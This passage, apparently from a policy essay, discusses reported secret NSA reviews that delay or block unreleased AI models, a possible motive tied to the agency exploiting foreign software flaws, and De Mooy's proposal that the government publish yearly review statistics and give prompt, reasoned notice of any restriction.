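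### Reviews nobody announces

The NSA's role may be larger than the order suggests. In August its deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). In December VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally delays them. He wrote that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models in what was in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime".

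VandeHei didn't identify the models or say how long the delays lasted. Some of the models may be the Anthropic and OpenAI ones whose restrictions were already public, so the number of hidden interventions could be small. He also thought the government's cooperation with the companies looked sensible, and the NSA has expertise that few other agencies can match.

The NSA exploits flaws in foreign computers, so it may not want a company to release a model that would help others find and repair those flaws. A secret review would hide that motive.

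De Mooy wants the government to publish each year how many models it reviews, how long the reviews take and what it decides. It should also announce any restriction promptly and give a reason. The yearly figures would help Congress judge whether reviews were delaying American companies, and a foreign agency would learn very little from them about how the NSA tests a model.
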